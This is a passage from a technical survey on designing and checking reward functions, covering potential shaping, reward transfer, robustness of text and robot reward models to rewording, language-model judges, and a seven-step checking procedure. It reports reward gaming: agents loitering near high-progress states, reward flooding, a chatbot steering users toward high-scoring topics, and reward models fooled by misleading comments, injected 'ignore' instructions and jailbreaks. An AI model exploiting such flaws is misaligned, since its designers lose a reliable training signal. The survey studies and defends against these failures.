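The experiments used simulated robot arms, with five runs per setting. The comparison method added the learned score directly to the reward for success, which interfered with learning when the arm had to press a button, turn on a burner or flip a light switch. Agents that used the score as a potential learned faster than unshaped agents in all five main tasks, although the model chose the right image only 55% to 75% of the time. In two further tasks, the model's choices were no better than chance, but the agents still did slightly better than unshaped ones. Müller and Kudenko then replaced the model with a program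 that always chose the wrong image. Agents learned more slowly than unshaped ones at first, but still came to optimise the true reward. The guarantee therefore held in these experiments, where the simulator itself reported success.

Training on a real robot requires a way to detect when the task is complete. In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimate progress from several cameras, use that estimate as the shaping potential, and count the task as done when it reaches 95%. If the estimate reaches 95% before the task is finished, the agent still gets the full success reward. Shaping then preserves this mistaken goal, because its guarantee applies to estimated success rather than real success.

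Even so, the exact form of the shaping mattered. On three real tasks, removing it cut the success rate from 85.0% to 41.3%, and the robots stayed in states where the task was nearly finished. Tan and colleagues explain this with the simpler reward Φ(s') − Φ(s), which omits the discount. Its discounted sum includes an extra reward of (1 − γ)Φ for every step spent in a state, so an agent can get a high return by staying where progress is high and avoiding a risky last move. *ProgAgent* (2026) and *Event2Reward* (2026) also use visual progress estimates as potentials.

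Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) deliberately give up the guarantee in *World Potential Model*. They train language agents on household and science tasks, using a frozen pretrained model to estimate how much of each task is done. Their shaping term uses the discount factor γ, but the program sums later rewards with a smaller factor, so the intermediate potentials no longer cancel and early progress counts for more. Success rates were 3.1 to 8.3 percentage points higher than with training on final outcomes alone. That baseline had no shaping, so the gain may have come from shaping itself rather than from breaking the guarantee.

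A proof of invariance can also go untested in training. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) prove invariance for shaping with a language model's scores. They confirm it in a world with three states, using potentials up to 20 times as large as the reward. But they switched shaping off in their training run because two model calls per step would have taken weeks. They also warn that a bad potential can slow learning without limit.

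### Why a reward can fail when the dynamics change

Potential shaping is harmless under any dynamics only if its formula uses the actual next state. A reward learned over only states and actions has to use the expected next state instead. Suppose "right" leads from a cell with potential 0 to one with potential 10, and γ is 0.9. The learned reward then includes 9 points for choosing "right" in that cell. If a wall later blocks the move, the agent can stay in place and collect 9 points each time it tries "right", although true shaping would give 0.

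Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call such a reward entangled with the training dynamics and propose learning a reward that depends only on the state. The argument is easiest to follow when the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward also depends only on the state. If a learned state-only reward reproduces the behaviour of a noisy expert, it can differ from the true one only by γf(s') − f(s) for some function f. That difference can't depend on the action, so f must have the same value in every state the agent can reach from s in one step. Two states that share a predecessor therefore have the same value of f. If chains of such pairs connect all the states, f is constant everywhere, and the learned reward is the true one plus a constant.

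The assumptions exclude some ordinary goals, such as one that includes a penalty for each hour of heating. The penalty depends on the action, so a reward based only on temperature cannot express it. The connection condition fails in a fixed cycle, where every state has a single successor. Adding a constant to the reward is harmless only if the task never ends.

Fu and colleagues also state a converse, that a reward which stays correct under all dynamics must depend on the state alone. As written, this conflicts with the shaping theorem, because r(s) + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) depends on the actual next state yet stays correct. The converse does hold for rewards that depend only on the state and action. If every action in a state leads to the same next state, the true reward makes those actions equally good, so a learned reward that is higher for one of them wrongly makes the others suboptimal.

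The AIRL algorithm trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from the agent's. The classifier's score has the form g(s) + γh(s') − h(s), so that h can absorb the shaping, and the designer keeps only g, which depends only on the state. In a maze where a wall moved after training, only agents trained on this state-only reward reached the goal consistently. In a harder test, a simulated four-legged robot lost the use of two legs. New agents trained on the state-only reward learned to crawl forwards and scored 130, while a policy that imitated the original expert scored −59. Agents trained on the true reward scored 316. Restricting the reward to states can also lower scores when the environment stays the same. On a simulated running cheetah, the state-only version scored 892 and the unrestricted one 1,840.

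The success in the maze did not carry over to PointMaze. Gleave and colleagues trained new agents there on a state-only adversarial reward, and the agents failed even with the wall in its original place. The theorem assumes that learning has converged, but training can end before it does. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) reports better results on five simulated robots under changed dynamics, using an added penalty that favours rewards valid across different demonstrators.

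### Learning from a robot that looks different

These transfer tests change the dynamics but not the encoding. According to *Yuheng* (2026), rewards that measure distances between encoded images get worse when appearance changes because of a different viewpoint, lighting or robot body.

Yang, Zu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model*, train one robot with a reward learned from videos of another. The expert is orange. The learner is grey in eight simulated tasks, and in three others it has a thicker body, which also changes how it moves. One network learns to turn images of the learner into images of the expert, using only footage of both robots moving at random. A second learns from the expert's videos to predict the next frame. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the second network assigns to the learner's translated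 frame, plus an exploration bonus. In effect, the method uses the learned translation to turn a reward on the expert's images into a reward on the learner's images.

Yang and colleagues trained agents for ten million steps, with three runs per setting, and scored them with the true task reward. Their method beat three alternatives on most tasks. Without translation, the same kind of video reward still worked reasonably well for the grey robots, but its performance collapsed for the thicker ones.

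The quality of the translation mattered more for some goals than for others. On more forgiving locomotion tasks, a mediocre translator did as well as the best one or better. On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, a slightly worse translator caused complete failure. Small errors in the pole's apparent angle matter a great deal in that task, so an average measure of image quality isn't enough to show that a map between encodings is accurate enough to use.

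The reward also favours looking like the expert, which is not quite the same as achieving the expert's goal. A robot with two disabled legs has to crawl, and a video model trained on healthy robots would probably give crawling a low score. The experiments with thicker bodies did not test this, because roughly the same movements still worked. On a real robot arm, the learned reward followed the true one closely in recorded episodes, but Yang and colleagues did not train an agent with it.

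*GenFlowRL* (2025) avoids part of the problem by tracking the object's movement instead of the body's. Its reward, taken from videos of human hands, rose steadily as a robot arm carried out four tasks. The arm's movements were planned to match the demonstrations, so the test does not show whether the reward falls when a movement goes wrong.

### What a failed run leaves open

When an agent fails on a translated reward, the cause may be something other than the translation. Yang and colleagues removed the exploration bonus while leaving the video reward unchanged. Results improved on some tasks and became much worse on others, including the running cheetah. An engineer who had tried only the version without the bonus could have blamed the video reward for a failure caused by poor exploration.

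If a good policy is available, one can separate the two explanations by scoring it and the failed agent with the training reward. If the good policy scores higher, the learner failed to find it even though the reward ranked it above the failed agent's behaviour. If the failed agent scores higher, the problem is in the reward itself, which gives the bad behaviour a higher score.

The scores must use the same discount as the guarantee. With discounting, reaching the goal in the grid in 20 steps is worth about 1.78 and running out of time is worth at most 1, so reaching the goal was the better outcome even for the agents that looped and never reached it. Without discounting, those agents' totals make running out of time look better.

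## Tests of language-model reward models on reworded text

Researchers can test a text reward model without training an agent on it. They reword the model's input and check whether its score changes.

A reward model for text is usually a language model trained further so that it takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a numerical score r(x, y). Developers use the score to pick the best of several answers, or as the reward when they train a chatbot. Other reward models, called generative, compare two answers and indicate which is better.

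Here the wording is the state encoding. "Dolphin and shark" and "Shark and dolphin" are the same answer to a request for two sea animals, so a model that scores the quality of answers should score them almost equally. Changes of layout, such as extra spaces around punctuation, should also barely affect the score. No formula can establish that two texts mean the same thing, as one can for temperatures in different units, so people or other language models have to decide which texts are equivalent.

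### What pairwise training leaves open

Developers often train reward models on pairs of answers to the same prompt, each with a label for the answer that someone preferred. The usual model of these choices, the Bradley–Terry model, gives the probability that answer y₁ beats answer y₂ as

1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])).

Suppose someone asks why a radiator is cold at the top. One answer explains how to let out the trapped air and scores 2, while a vaguer answer scores 1. The difference is 1, so the first answer is preferred with probability 0.73. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to this prompt makes the scores 7 and 6, but the difference and the probability stay the same.

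Any function f(x) of the prompt alone cancels in the same way, because both scores contain it. Training only makes the recorded choices more probable, so no number of such comparisons can determine f. The comparisons do determine the scale of the scores, as other noisy comparisons do, because doubling the scores to 4 and 2 would raise the probability to 0.88.

This offset is a form of potential shaping. If the prompt is the starting state and the answer is a single action that ends the task, shaping adds −Φ(x) to the reward, so setting Φ(x) = −f(x) gives the offset f(x). The offset therefore does not change which answer to a prompt scores highest, or how policies are ordered if the chatbot does not influence the prompts it receives.

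The offset matters when a program compares scores across prompts. Suppose two answers to a second question score 3 and 0, and a developer keeps only answers above 2.5 as training data. Without the offset, the filter keeps only the answer that scored 3. With 5 added to the score of each radiator answer, it also keeps both of those, including the vague one. The offset also matters in conversations. If a program scores each turn separately and adds up the scores, a chatbot can gain 5 points by steering the user towards asking about radiators.

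Rewording a prompt may shift the scores of all its answers by the same amount, which does no harm, so a tester should look at the gaps between the scores. But if only one answer is reworded, any change in its score also changes its gap to the others.

### reWordBench: 28 ways to change the text

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, altered the examples in RewardBench, an existing test in which a reward model has to score the better of two answers higher. They usually altered both answers in the same way, so that a loss of style would affect both and the ranking should stay the same. Their 28 transformations are of three types:

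- Nine use fixed templates. They add quotation marks, spaces around punctuation, a random Twitter handle, a random web address or empty phrases such as "and true is true". Two paste the better answer before or after the prompt with an instruction to ignore it, and two put the prompt into a simple cipher.
- Ten imitate natural variation. They include a paraphrase by a language model, translation into Spanish and back, conversion to speech and back, and characters that look like ordinary letters but have different codes. Five introduce spelling errors and one deletes a word.
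- Nine target particular subjects. Four alter Python programs, one swaps the formats of the final answers in mathematics, and four wrap a harmful request in a "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training.

The researchers tested ten of the highest-scoring public models on RewardBench in December 2024. The models had 3 to 70 billion parameters; seven produced scores and three were generative. The table gives the percentage of pairs that three of the models ranked correctly before and after some of the changes, where random guessing would get 50%.

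| Change | Skywork-Reward, 8B | InternLM2, 20B | Skywork-Critic, 70B (generative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks around every text | 91 → 92 | 92 → 91 | 95 → 95 |
| Typing errors from neighbouring keys | 91 → 87 | 88 → 82 | 92 → 90 |
| Paraphrase | 91 → 75 | 88 → 80 | 92 → 82 |
| Look-alike characters | 90 → 59 | 88 → 53 | 92 → 59 |
| Prompt in a cipher (each letter moved 13 places) | 91 → 66 | 92 → 68 | 95 → 86 |
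| Mathematics answer formats swapped | 95 → 73 | 94 → 95 | 97 → 83 |
| Comment "bad" after each line of both programs | 93 → 93 | 96 → 94 | 99 → 99 |
| Comment "bad" in the right program, "good" in the wrong one | 93 → 22 | 96 → 56 | 99 → 42 |
| The other program appended where it never runs | 93 → 15 | 96 → 39 | 99 → 49 |
| One of the four jailbreaks | 91 → 90 | 87 → 32 | 92 → 89 |

Model size gave little protection. One 70-billion-parameter model dropped from 91% to 8% under the same jailbreak, and an 8-billion-parameter model dropped from 92% to 19% under the other cipher. Of the seven scoring models, the one that was most accurate on the original test was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 transformations.

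The format of the answers explains the mathematics result. In the original test, every correct solution puts its final answer in a box and every wrong one puts it under a heading. A model can score well by recognising the box, but a model that relies on this will score badly when the formats are swapped.

Some of the drops are more serious than others. Misleading comments in code are meant to trick the model, and a cipher also tests whether the model can decode the prompt. Paraphrases are closer to what a reward model receives in use, and they still lowered accuracy by 8 to 16 points in the table. A drop in accuracy is also a net figure, so if a change corrects as many rankings as it spoils, accuracy stays the same even when many preferences have flipped. One 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 70% to 91% when both programs had "bad" comments, which is also a failure of invariance.

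### Training a model to score paraphrases alike

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model with an extra penalty. For each answer y with a human score s, a language model wrote a paraphrase ỹ, and training minimised the average of

(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²,

with α usually set to 10. Suppose the human score is 3, and the model gives the original 3.2 and the paraphrase 2.2. The first term is only 0.04, but the second is 10, so training mainly pulls the two scores together. The first term also fixes the offset that pairwise training leaves open, because it uses absolute scores.

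The table compares this model with one that had ordinary training, as percentages of pairs ranked correctly.

| Part of the test | Original text, ordinary | Original text, with penalty | Altered text, ordinary | Altered text, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 90.5 | 78.3 | 82.6 |
| Harder chat | 70.6 | 66.4 | 54.1 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 78.9 | 75.3 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 84.9 | 65.9 | 69.1 |

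The penalty improved accuracy on altered text in every part except safety, but lowered accuracy on the original text in all four. In safety, accuracy dropped less with the penalty only because it was lower to begin with. Adding the paraphrases as ordinary training examples, without the penalty, reduced the drops less.

Surprisingly, training on paraphrases helped mostly with other kinds of changes to the text. On harder chat, the drop under paraphrase shrank only from 6.6 to 6.4 points, while the average drop under the other changes shrank from 17.1 to 8.9. The training apparently made the model less sensitive to surface features in general.

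The researchers also used both models to choose the best of 64 answers from a chatbot. A language model that compared the two models' choices preferred the penalised model's in up to 59% of cases. The same language model had written the paraphrases for training, so a comparison by people would be stronger evidence.

### Crome: training on what should matter as well

Training a reward model on paraphrases teaches it which differences between answers to ignore, but not which ones affect quality. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) present Crome, a method that adds training examples for both. They assume that an answer's quality depends only on "causal" attributes, such as factual accuracy and relevance, and not on "spurious" ones, such as length or formatting, that merely correlate with quality in the training data.

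A language model first lists the causal attributes for a question. It then rewrites an answer to make one attribute better or worse while changing as little else as possible, for example by adding a factual error to a correct answer. Each original and its rewrite form a causal pair, labeled to show which version is better.

For the neutral pairs, the method takes two existing answers and attaches them to an unrelated question. Neither answer is now relevant, so the label is a tie, even if one is longer or better organised. With Δ for the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

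−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)], where σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ)).

This loss is lowest, at 0.69, when Δ is 0, and rises to 1.13 when one answer scores 2 points more than the other. The prompt-only offset cancels here too. A tie between two irrelevant answers therefore cannot teach the model that irrelevant answers are bad. To learn that, the model needs pairs in which one answer is more relevant than the other.

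In one comparison, all the reward models started from the same 9-billion-parameter language model, and a freely available model wrote the extra examples for Crome. Average accuracy on reWordBench's altered texts was 60.0% with ordinary training, 64.7% with RRM, an earlier robust-training method, and 67.9% with Crome. On the original RewardBench, the three methods scored 80.6%, 82.5% and 85.2%, so Crome gained robustness without the loss of accuracy that came with the paraphrase penalty. When a stronger model wrote the examples, Crome did better than the alternatives on 21 of 23 transformations.

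In that comparison, however, Crome scored lower than RRM on harder chat (68.8% versus 72.0%). Much of the brittleness also remained. Even with the stronger model's examples, Crome's accuracy was about 20% lower on altered text than on the original, compared with 22% for RRM. Srivastava and colleagues had to reconstruct reWordBench because its data were not public, so their figures are not directly comparable with those of Wu and colleagues.

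### Reward models in 2026

Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested 24 reward models on whether they can follow a user's style preferences. Each example has four answers in different styles. Each answer is the best fit for one prompt, which is written in three wordings. The most accurate model that outputs scores, Skywork-Reward-V2 with 8 billion parameters, ranked the best-fitting answer above another in 70.0% of pairs. It put all four answers in the same order under all three wordings in only 58.0% of cases.

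This measure is strict, since swapping the third and fourth answers counts as a failure. Even so, the judging method made a large difference. A 235-billion-parameter language model that wrote out a full ranking was almost as accurate, at 69.8%, but its ranking stayed the same in only 16.3% of cases. When it scored each answer separately, consistency rose to 40.0% and accuracy fell to 58.1%.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), by contrast, reports that reward models' preferences persist after a language model paraphrases every answer. In each of its pairs, one answer follows the user's requirements and the other violates them. Such a large difference in content may survive paraphrasing even where a finer difference in style would not.

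Robotics provides the clearest test because the behaviour can stay the same while the goal is reworded. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) used 2,390 recordings of real robots and 21,673 rewordings of their instructions. Vision-language models scored each recording from 1 to 5. One recording scored 1 with the instruction "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and 5 with "After picking radish, place in pink bowl". The table shows how often a recording received both a failing score (1 or 2) and a passing score (4 or 5) under different wordings of its goal.

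| Model | Synonyms | Different sentence structure | Action reworded as a result, or the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48.3% | 56.3% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.3% | 20.4% | 30.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1% | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| RoboReward-8B | 3.4% | 10.2% | 11.4% |
| RoboReward-4B | 3.4% | 7.2% | 8.6% |

The RoboReward models, which were trained on robot recordings labeled with progress scores, gave more consistent scores across rewordings than much larger general-purpose models. Within a model family, larger models were not more consistent. Letting models reason before scoring helped some and harmed others.

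A contradiction of this kind could be harmless. If a new wording raised the scores of all recordings equally, some would cross from failing to passing, but the best would still rank first. Jeung and colleagues therefore also had 11 models choose the best of 20 recordings for a task. Models with more contradictions chose worse recordings, with a correlation of 0.88 between the contradiction rate and the progress lost. An equal shift in scores therefore does not fully explain the contradictions, although 11 models are few and the weaker ones may be worse at both tasks for other reasons.

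They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a penalty on the variance of its scores across wordings. Contradictions under the hardest rewordings fell from 20.0% to 5.7%, and the average error fell from 1.02 points to 0.37. But the baseline was the same model before this training, and the training also taught it the correct progress scores. RoboReward-4B, which is the same size, had a contradiction rate of 8.6%, so the penalty itself may account for only a small part of the improvement.

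### Language models as judges

Developers also ask general-purpose language models to judge text without training them as reward models. The instruction to the judge is then part of the specification. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges 880 items, each with two versions of the instruction. One version asks whether a statement is "factually correct", and another asks whether it is "accurate".

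Judges' answers can also vary when the instruction stays the same, so the researchers ran each version twice and subtracted this noise. On average, rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 percentage points for rating the coherence of summaries, 5.7 for factual accuracy, 4.5 for choosing the better of two answers and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant of two passages. Related models from one company are not independent evidence, and after allowing for this, only the effects for coherence and factual accuracy were clearly above 2 points, the smallest effect the researchers considered important in practice.

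Much of the effect on coherence comes from its five-point scale, which gives a judge's rating more ways to change. When the researchers merged the ratings into "high" and "low", the loss fell to 7.4 points.

Subtracting the noise can also hide instability. One DeepSeek judge gave the same coherence rating 62.8% of the time after the instruction was reworded and 63.0% of the time when it was identical. The difference is almost zero because the judge was unreliable even without a rewording. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore left out results where a judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time.

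In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect with five judge models and five wordings of each instruction. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.89 when the instruction stayed the same and averaged 0.40 across wordings, although the paper's summary gives the second figure as 0.24. It was 0.80 for people given the same rewordings. The models were most consistent when checking answers against supplied evidence (0.69) and least consistent when rating the overall quality of a dialogue (0.26).

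Part of the gap between the two studies comes from how they measured agreement. If two wordings produce the same verdict on 90% of items, and each produces "yes" 90% of the time, chance alone would produce 82% agreement. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is then (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. The studies also used different models, tasks and rewordings, so neither figure is a general rate for language-model judges.

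Repeating one instruction many times does not remove the effect of its wording. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges compared answers to ten questions 20 times with each of two equivalent instructions, and the majority verdict still differed between the instructions for several questions. Averaging over different wordings works better. Subasic and colleagues report that a selective form of averaging achieves 86% of the robustness of using all five wordings, with about twice the compute of a single judgement instead of five times.

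### When rewording should change the score

Rewording can change a text's quality, for example by dropping a qualification or making an explanation clearer, but many of these tests assume that it doesn't. Srivastava and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer other kinds of neutral pair to paraphrases. In the robot study, adding a word such as "slowly" changes the goal, so three language models had to approve each rewording. In a sample of 210 rewordings, the models rejected 24 of the 25 that people considered different in meaning, but also 17 that people accepted. Bellibatlu and colleagues checked the form of their 40 pairs of instructions, but had no independent assessment of whether the two versions in each pair call for the same judgement.

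A reward model can also be too invariant. In one example from Zhou and Li, a user asks what armed robbery is. A short, formal answer suits someone who wants a precise legal definition, and a long, casual one suits a safety workshop for teenagers. A model that ignored length and formality for every prompt could not use them to score the more fitting answer higher. Training for invariance removes distinctions, as merging states does, and which distinctions matter here depends on the prompt.

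Each method therefore requires a decision about which differences count. This depends on what the paraphrasing model treats as the same meaning for the paraphrase penalty, and on the list of causal attributes for Crome. If that list omits politeness, for example, no causal pair will be designed to train the model to reward it.

Stability is also no evidence that a model rewards the right things. A model that gives every answer a 3 is perfectly stable, and a model that scores flattery too highly will do so in every rewording that keeps the flattery. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the fewest contradictions of the general-purpose models when the rewordings used synonyms, but its scores were wrong by an average of 1.0 on the five-point scale. In the coherence task of Bellibatlu and colleagues, the most accurate judge gave the same rating under both wordings for 83% of summaries but matched the human rating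 for only 45%. A judge that always answered "4" would have matched 35%.

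## Checking in practice: studies of reward designers and a procedure

Engineers usually design a reward by trial and error. They write one, train an agent, look at its behaviour and adjust the numbers. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues report that 92% of the 24 practitioners they surveyed had designed their latest reward this way.

### How experts write rewards

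Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, write a reward for a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many steps as possible without hunger, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty at random. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

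Of the 30 rewards, 25 had the right optimal policy when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. One participant gave a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The optimal policy for this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the numbers look sensible, because staying earns 0.3 on most steps while a trip to the food risks steps at −1. Most participants (83%) chose numbers by judging how good each condition was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time.

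Designing a reward by trial and error also fits it to the learning program used. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards for this task and ranked the rewards by the agents' results. Changing only the learning rate, which can't change the goal, produced a nearly unrelated ranking (rank correlation 0.11, where 1 means the same order). In the study of experts, 15 of 22 participants abandoned a reward that did better than their final one under at least one of three standard algorithms. A difference of about four steps per 200-step episode was enough to count as better, so chance may explain some of these cases.

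### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

EPIC and similar distances can't show whether a reward is right unless the true reward is available for comparison. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use a person's preferences instead. The person compares pairs of trajectories, or of gambles between trajectories, and a program checks which of each pair has the higher expected return under the reward. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is

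(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

where P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward order the same way, Q the number they order in opposite ways, X the number tied only under the reward, and Y the number tied only for the person. It runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

For example, suppose a reward gives a safe drive a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A 90% chance of a safe drive with a 10% chance of a crash is worth 4, so the reward ranks this gamble above staying parked, whereas a person would probably prefer to stay parked. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The coefficient weights all six pairs equally, even though the one wrong pair determines whether the car sets out.

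In tasks that never end, rescaling the reward by a positive factor or adding a constant leaves the coefficient unchanged. Potential shaping also leaves it unchanged if both members of each pair have the same distribution of starting states. Otherwise, shaping can reverse the order of the two members.

To test the coefficient, Muslimani and colleagues had 11 practitioners repeatedly choose the better of two rewards for the food-and-water task. Participants chose the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient, 93% with it, and 95% when they also saw a plot of the rankings. With the coefficient alone, their average rating of mental workload fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a scale from 1 to 7. But the "expert" preferences came from the task's own performance measure, so the coefficient gave participants unusually reliable information about the right answer. The study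 also didn't count the time a real expert would need to rank the trajectories.

In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. All of them saw the returns of the example trajectories, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on the rewards from those six landed on the target 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five (p = 0.042). The standard error for the group without the coefficient was 20 percentage points, which fits one successful reward and four that almost always failed, so a single participant could have changed the result. Participants with the coefficient still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 without it.

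### Rewards written by language models

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 write rewards as short programs for grid tasks, such as finding a key and opening a door. They found two common failures:

- Reward flooding, in which small payments on every step outweigh the reward for finishing. One program paid 0.02 for each step forward, and its agent walked in circles and finished the task only about 5% of the time.
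- Misreading the interface, for example by using the wrong number for an action or a data field that doesn't exist. This is an encoding error, like reading a target of 20 °C as 20 °F.

A rarer failure was a bonus too small to help the agent learn.

The researchers then trained each agent briefly, sent the results and any warnings back to the model, and let it revise the reward up to three times. Success rose from 58.3% to 97.6% on one task and from 31.2% to 86.7% on another. But the revised rewards also benefited from a list of common mistakes. When the model had the same list and full documentation of the interface for its first attempt, the benefit of revising was unclear. Across three models and two tasks, none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With the full documentation, an automatic check found no invalid action numbers or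 undocumented fields in the rewards used for training, though this check can't catch a valid number for the wrong action.

Automatic warnings can also do harm. The program flagged a reward if agents collected a lot of it but succeeded less than 20% of the time. Simulated running tasks have no success criterion, so the program recorded zero success and flagged the reward every time. In response, the model removed useful parts of the reward.

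### A seven-step check

The following procedure combines these findings with the earlier theorems and experiments. No study has tested it as a whole.

| Step | What a pass rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Log situations with both encodings | Mismatched clocks or swapped sensors | Situations outside the log; facts that neither encoding records |
| 2. Pull both rewards back to the same transitions | A wrong unit or target within the logged range | Whether any remaining differences in the numbers affect behaviour |
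| 3. Put both in canonical form | Differences other than shaping and scale on the transitions checked | Other transitions; use with a different discount |
| 4. Compare them with weights taken from situations | Large differences in common situations | Differences in rare ones |
| 5. Calibrate with shaped and negated copies | Sampling noise large enough to hide the answer | Gaps in the log, which affect the copies too |
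| 6. Search for rare disagreements | Large disagreements wherever the search looked | Other places; mistakes that both rewards share |
| 7. Train in several environments | Costly differences in those environments, with those learning programs | Other environments and better learners |

Suppose the heating controller's old reward is −|C − 20|, and its new thermometer reads in Fahrenheit but can't read below 50 °F (10 °C). The new reward is −|F − 68| plus a progress bonus, which is potential shaping with Φ = −|F − 68| and a discount of 0.9.

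### Steps 1 to 3: from readings to comparable numbers

For a few weeks, both thermometers hang on the same wall. Every hour, a program records both readings, the heater setting, and anything else that affects either reward or the next temperature, such as whether the boiler works. Occasional random heater settings widen the range of temperatures. The readings should satisfy F = 1.8C + 32. If one clock is an hour slow, the readings won't satisfy this equation when the room is warming or cooling.

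The program then calculates both rewards for every logged move. Because of the progress bonus, they look quite different, so the next step is to remove the shaping. For hand-written formulas, the simplest canonical form uses a single reference state. With 20 °C as the reference, it is

R(s, s') + 0.9R(s', 20) − R(s, 20) − 0.9R(20, 20).

| Move | Old reward | New reward | Old, canonical | New, canonical |
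|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 18 °C | −2 | −3.24 | −2 | −3.6 |
| 18 to 20 °C | 0 | 3.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 to 18 °C | −2 | −6.84 | −2 | −3.6 |
| 20 to 20 °C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is 1.8 times the one before it, so the rewards are equivalent on these moves. If the engineer had copied the target as 20 °F, the last column would be 3.6, 0, 3.6 and 0. That is −1.8 times the old reward's column, because the copied reward is higher when the room is colder.

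Checking a trained reward model requires averaging over many states instead of using a single reference. In the quick version of EPIC, Gleave and colleagues use 4,096 transitions and 4,096 state-action pairs, which takes about 17 million reward evaluations. If the controller will stay in one building whose dynamics are known, a STARC canonical form also removes successor redistribution.

### Steps 4 and 5: a distance and its margin of error

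Suppose the log covers 1,000 hours. The room ends 400 of them at 20 °C, 595 at 18 or 22 °C, and five at 5 °C, after a boiler failure. The new thermometer shows 50 °F in those five hours, so the new reward, excluding the progress bonus, is −18 instead of −27, which is 1.8 times the old reward. With each logged hour weighted equally, the EPIC distance is 0.11, and it would be 0 without those five hours.

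Weighting every possible reading equally would make the result depend on the thermometer, as in the earlier calculation with duplicated states. On a Celsius scale from 0 to 30, whole-degree readings of 10 or below would get 35% of the weight. The new thermometer reads from 50 to 86 °F, so all those temperatures would show as 50 °F, a single reading with less than 3% of the weight.

Whether 0.11 is a real difference depends on the noise in the estimate. A designer can measure that noise by shaping the old reward with a potential about as large as the progress bonus, then estimating the shaped copy's distance from the original in the same way as for the new reward. If that distance is 0.10, the 0.11 could easily be noise, but if it is 0.01, the difference is probably real. A negated copy, also shaped, should have a distance near 1. In the Reacher experiment, even a shaped copy came out far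 from the original.

If both rewards are formulas and the estimates use the same sample, shaping cancels exactly and the calibration is trivial. The calibration matters when the rewards are known only for logged moves, or when the canonical form uses a trained value function. If the calibration is poor, more data or SRRD may help. Nyanhongo and colleagues also used regression to fill in missing rewards, and SRRD still did better than EPIC and DARD.

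### Step 6: showing disagreements to a person

To find disagreements, the program divides each reward's canonical values by their standard deviation, then sorts the logged moves by the gap between the two scaled values. The five cold hours have the largest gaps. The program should also evaluate both formulas at every temperature the building could reach, because Mirage, the trap reward from the maze experiment, looked almost perfect on data that rarely reached the trap. This search shows that the new reward stops decreasing once the temperature drops below 10 °C. For a learned reward with too many states to list, one could train an agent to seek out large gaps, although it may fail to find them.

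A person then compares the situations without seeing either reward's numbers. Suppose the situations are four days on which the room starts at the same temperature and quickly settles at 20, 15, 10 and 5 °C respectively. If the person prefers the warmer day in every pair, the old reward's alignment coefficient is 1. The new reward orders five pairs correctly but ties the days at 10 and 5 °C, so its coefficient is 5/√(6 × 5), or 0.91. The tie matters if pipes can freeze. The formula itself is correct, and the remedy is a thermometer with a wider range.

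### Step 7: training in an ordinary house and a difficult one

In a house where the boiler works, agents trained on either reward should keep the room at 20 °C. The second test environment should make the suspected difference matter, as the opposite corners did in the food-and-water task. Suppose the boiler has failed, and a small heater can hold the room at 10 °C instead of 5 °C. Under the old reward, using the heater raises the long-run return from −150 to −100. The new reward is the same with the heater on or off, so an agent trained on it may leave the heater off and lose 50 points under the old reward.

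An agent trained on the old reward in the same house gives a baseline. If it also leaves the heater off, the learning program is at fault. Results depend heavily on the training run and the learning settings, so several of each are necessary. In the spacecraft study, Muslimani and colleagues tested each reward with 125 landings from five training runs.

### When the true reward is unknown

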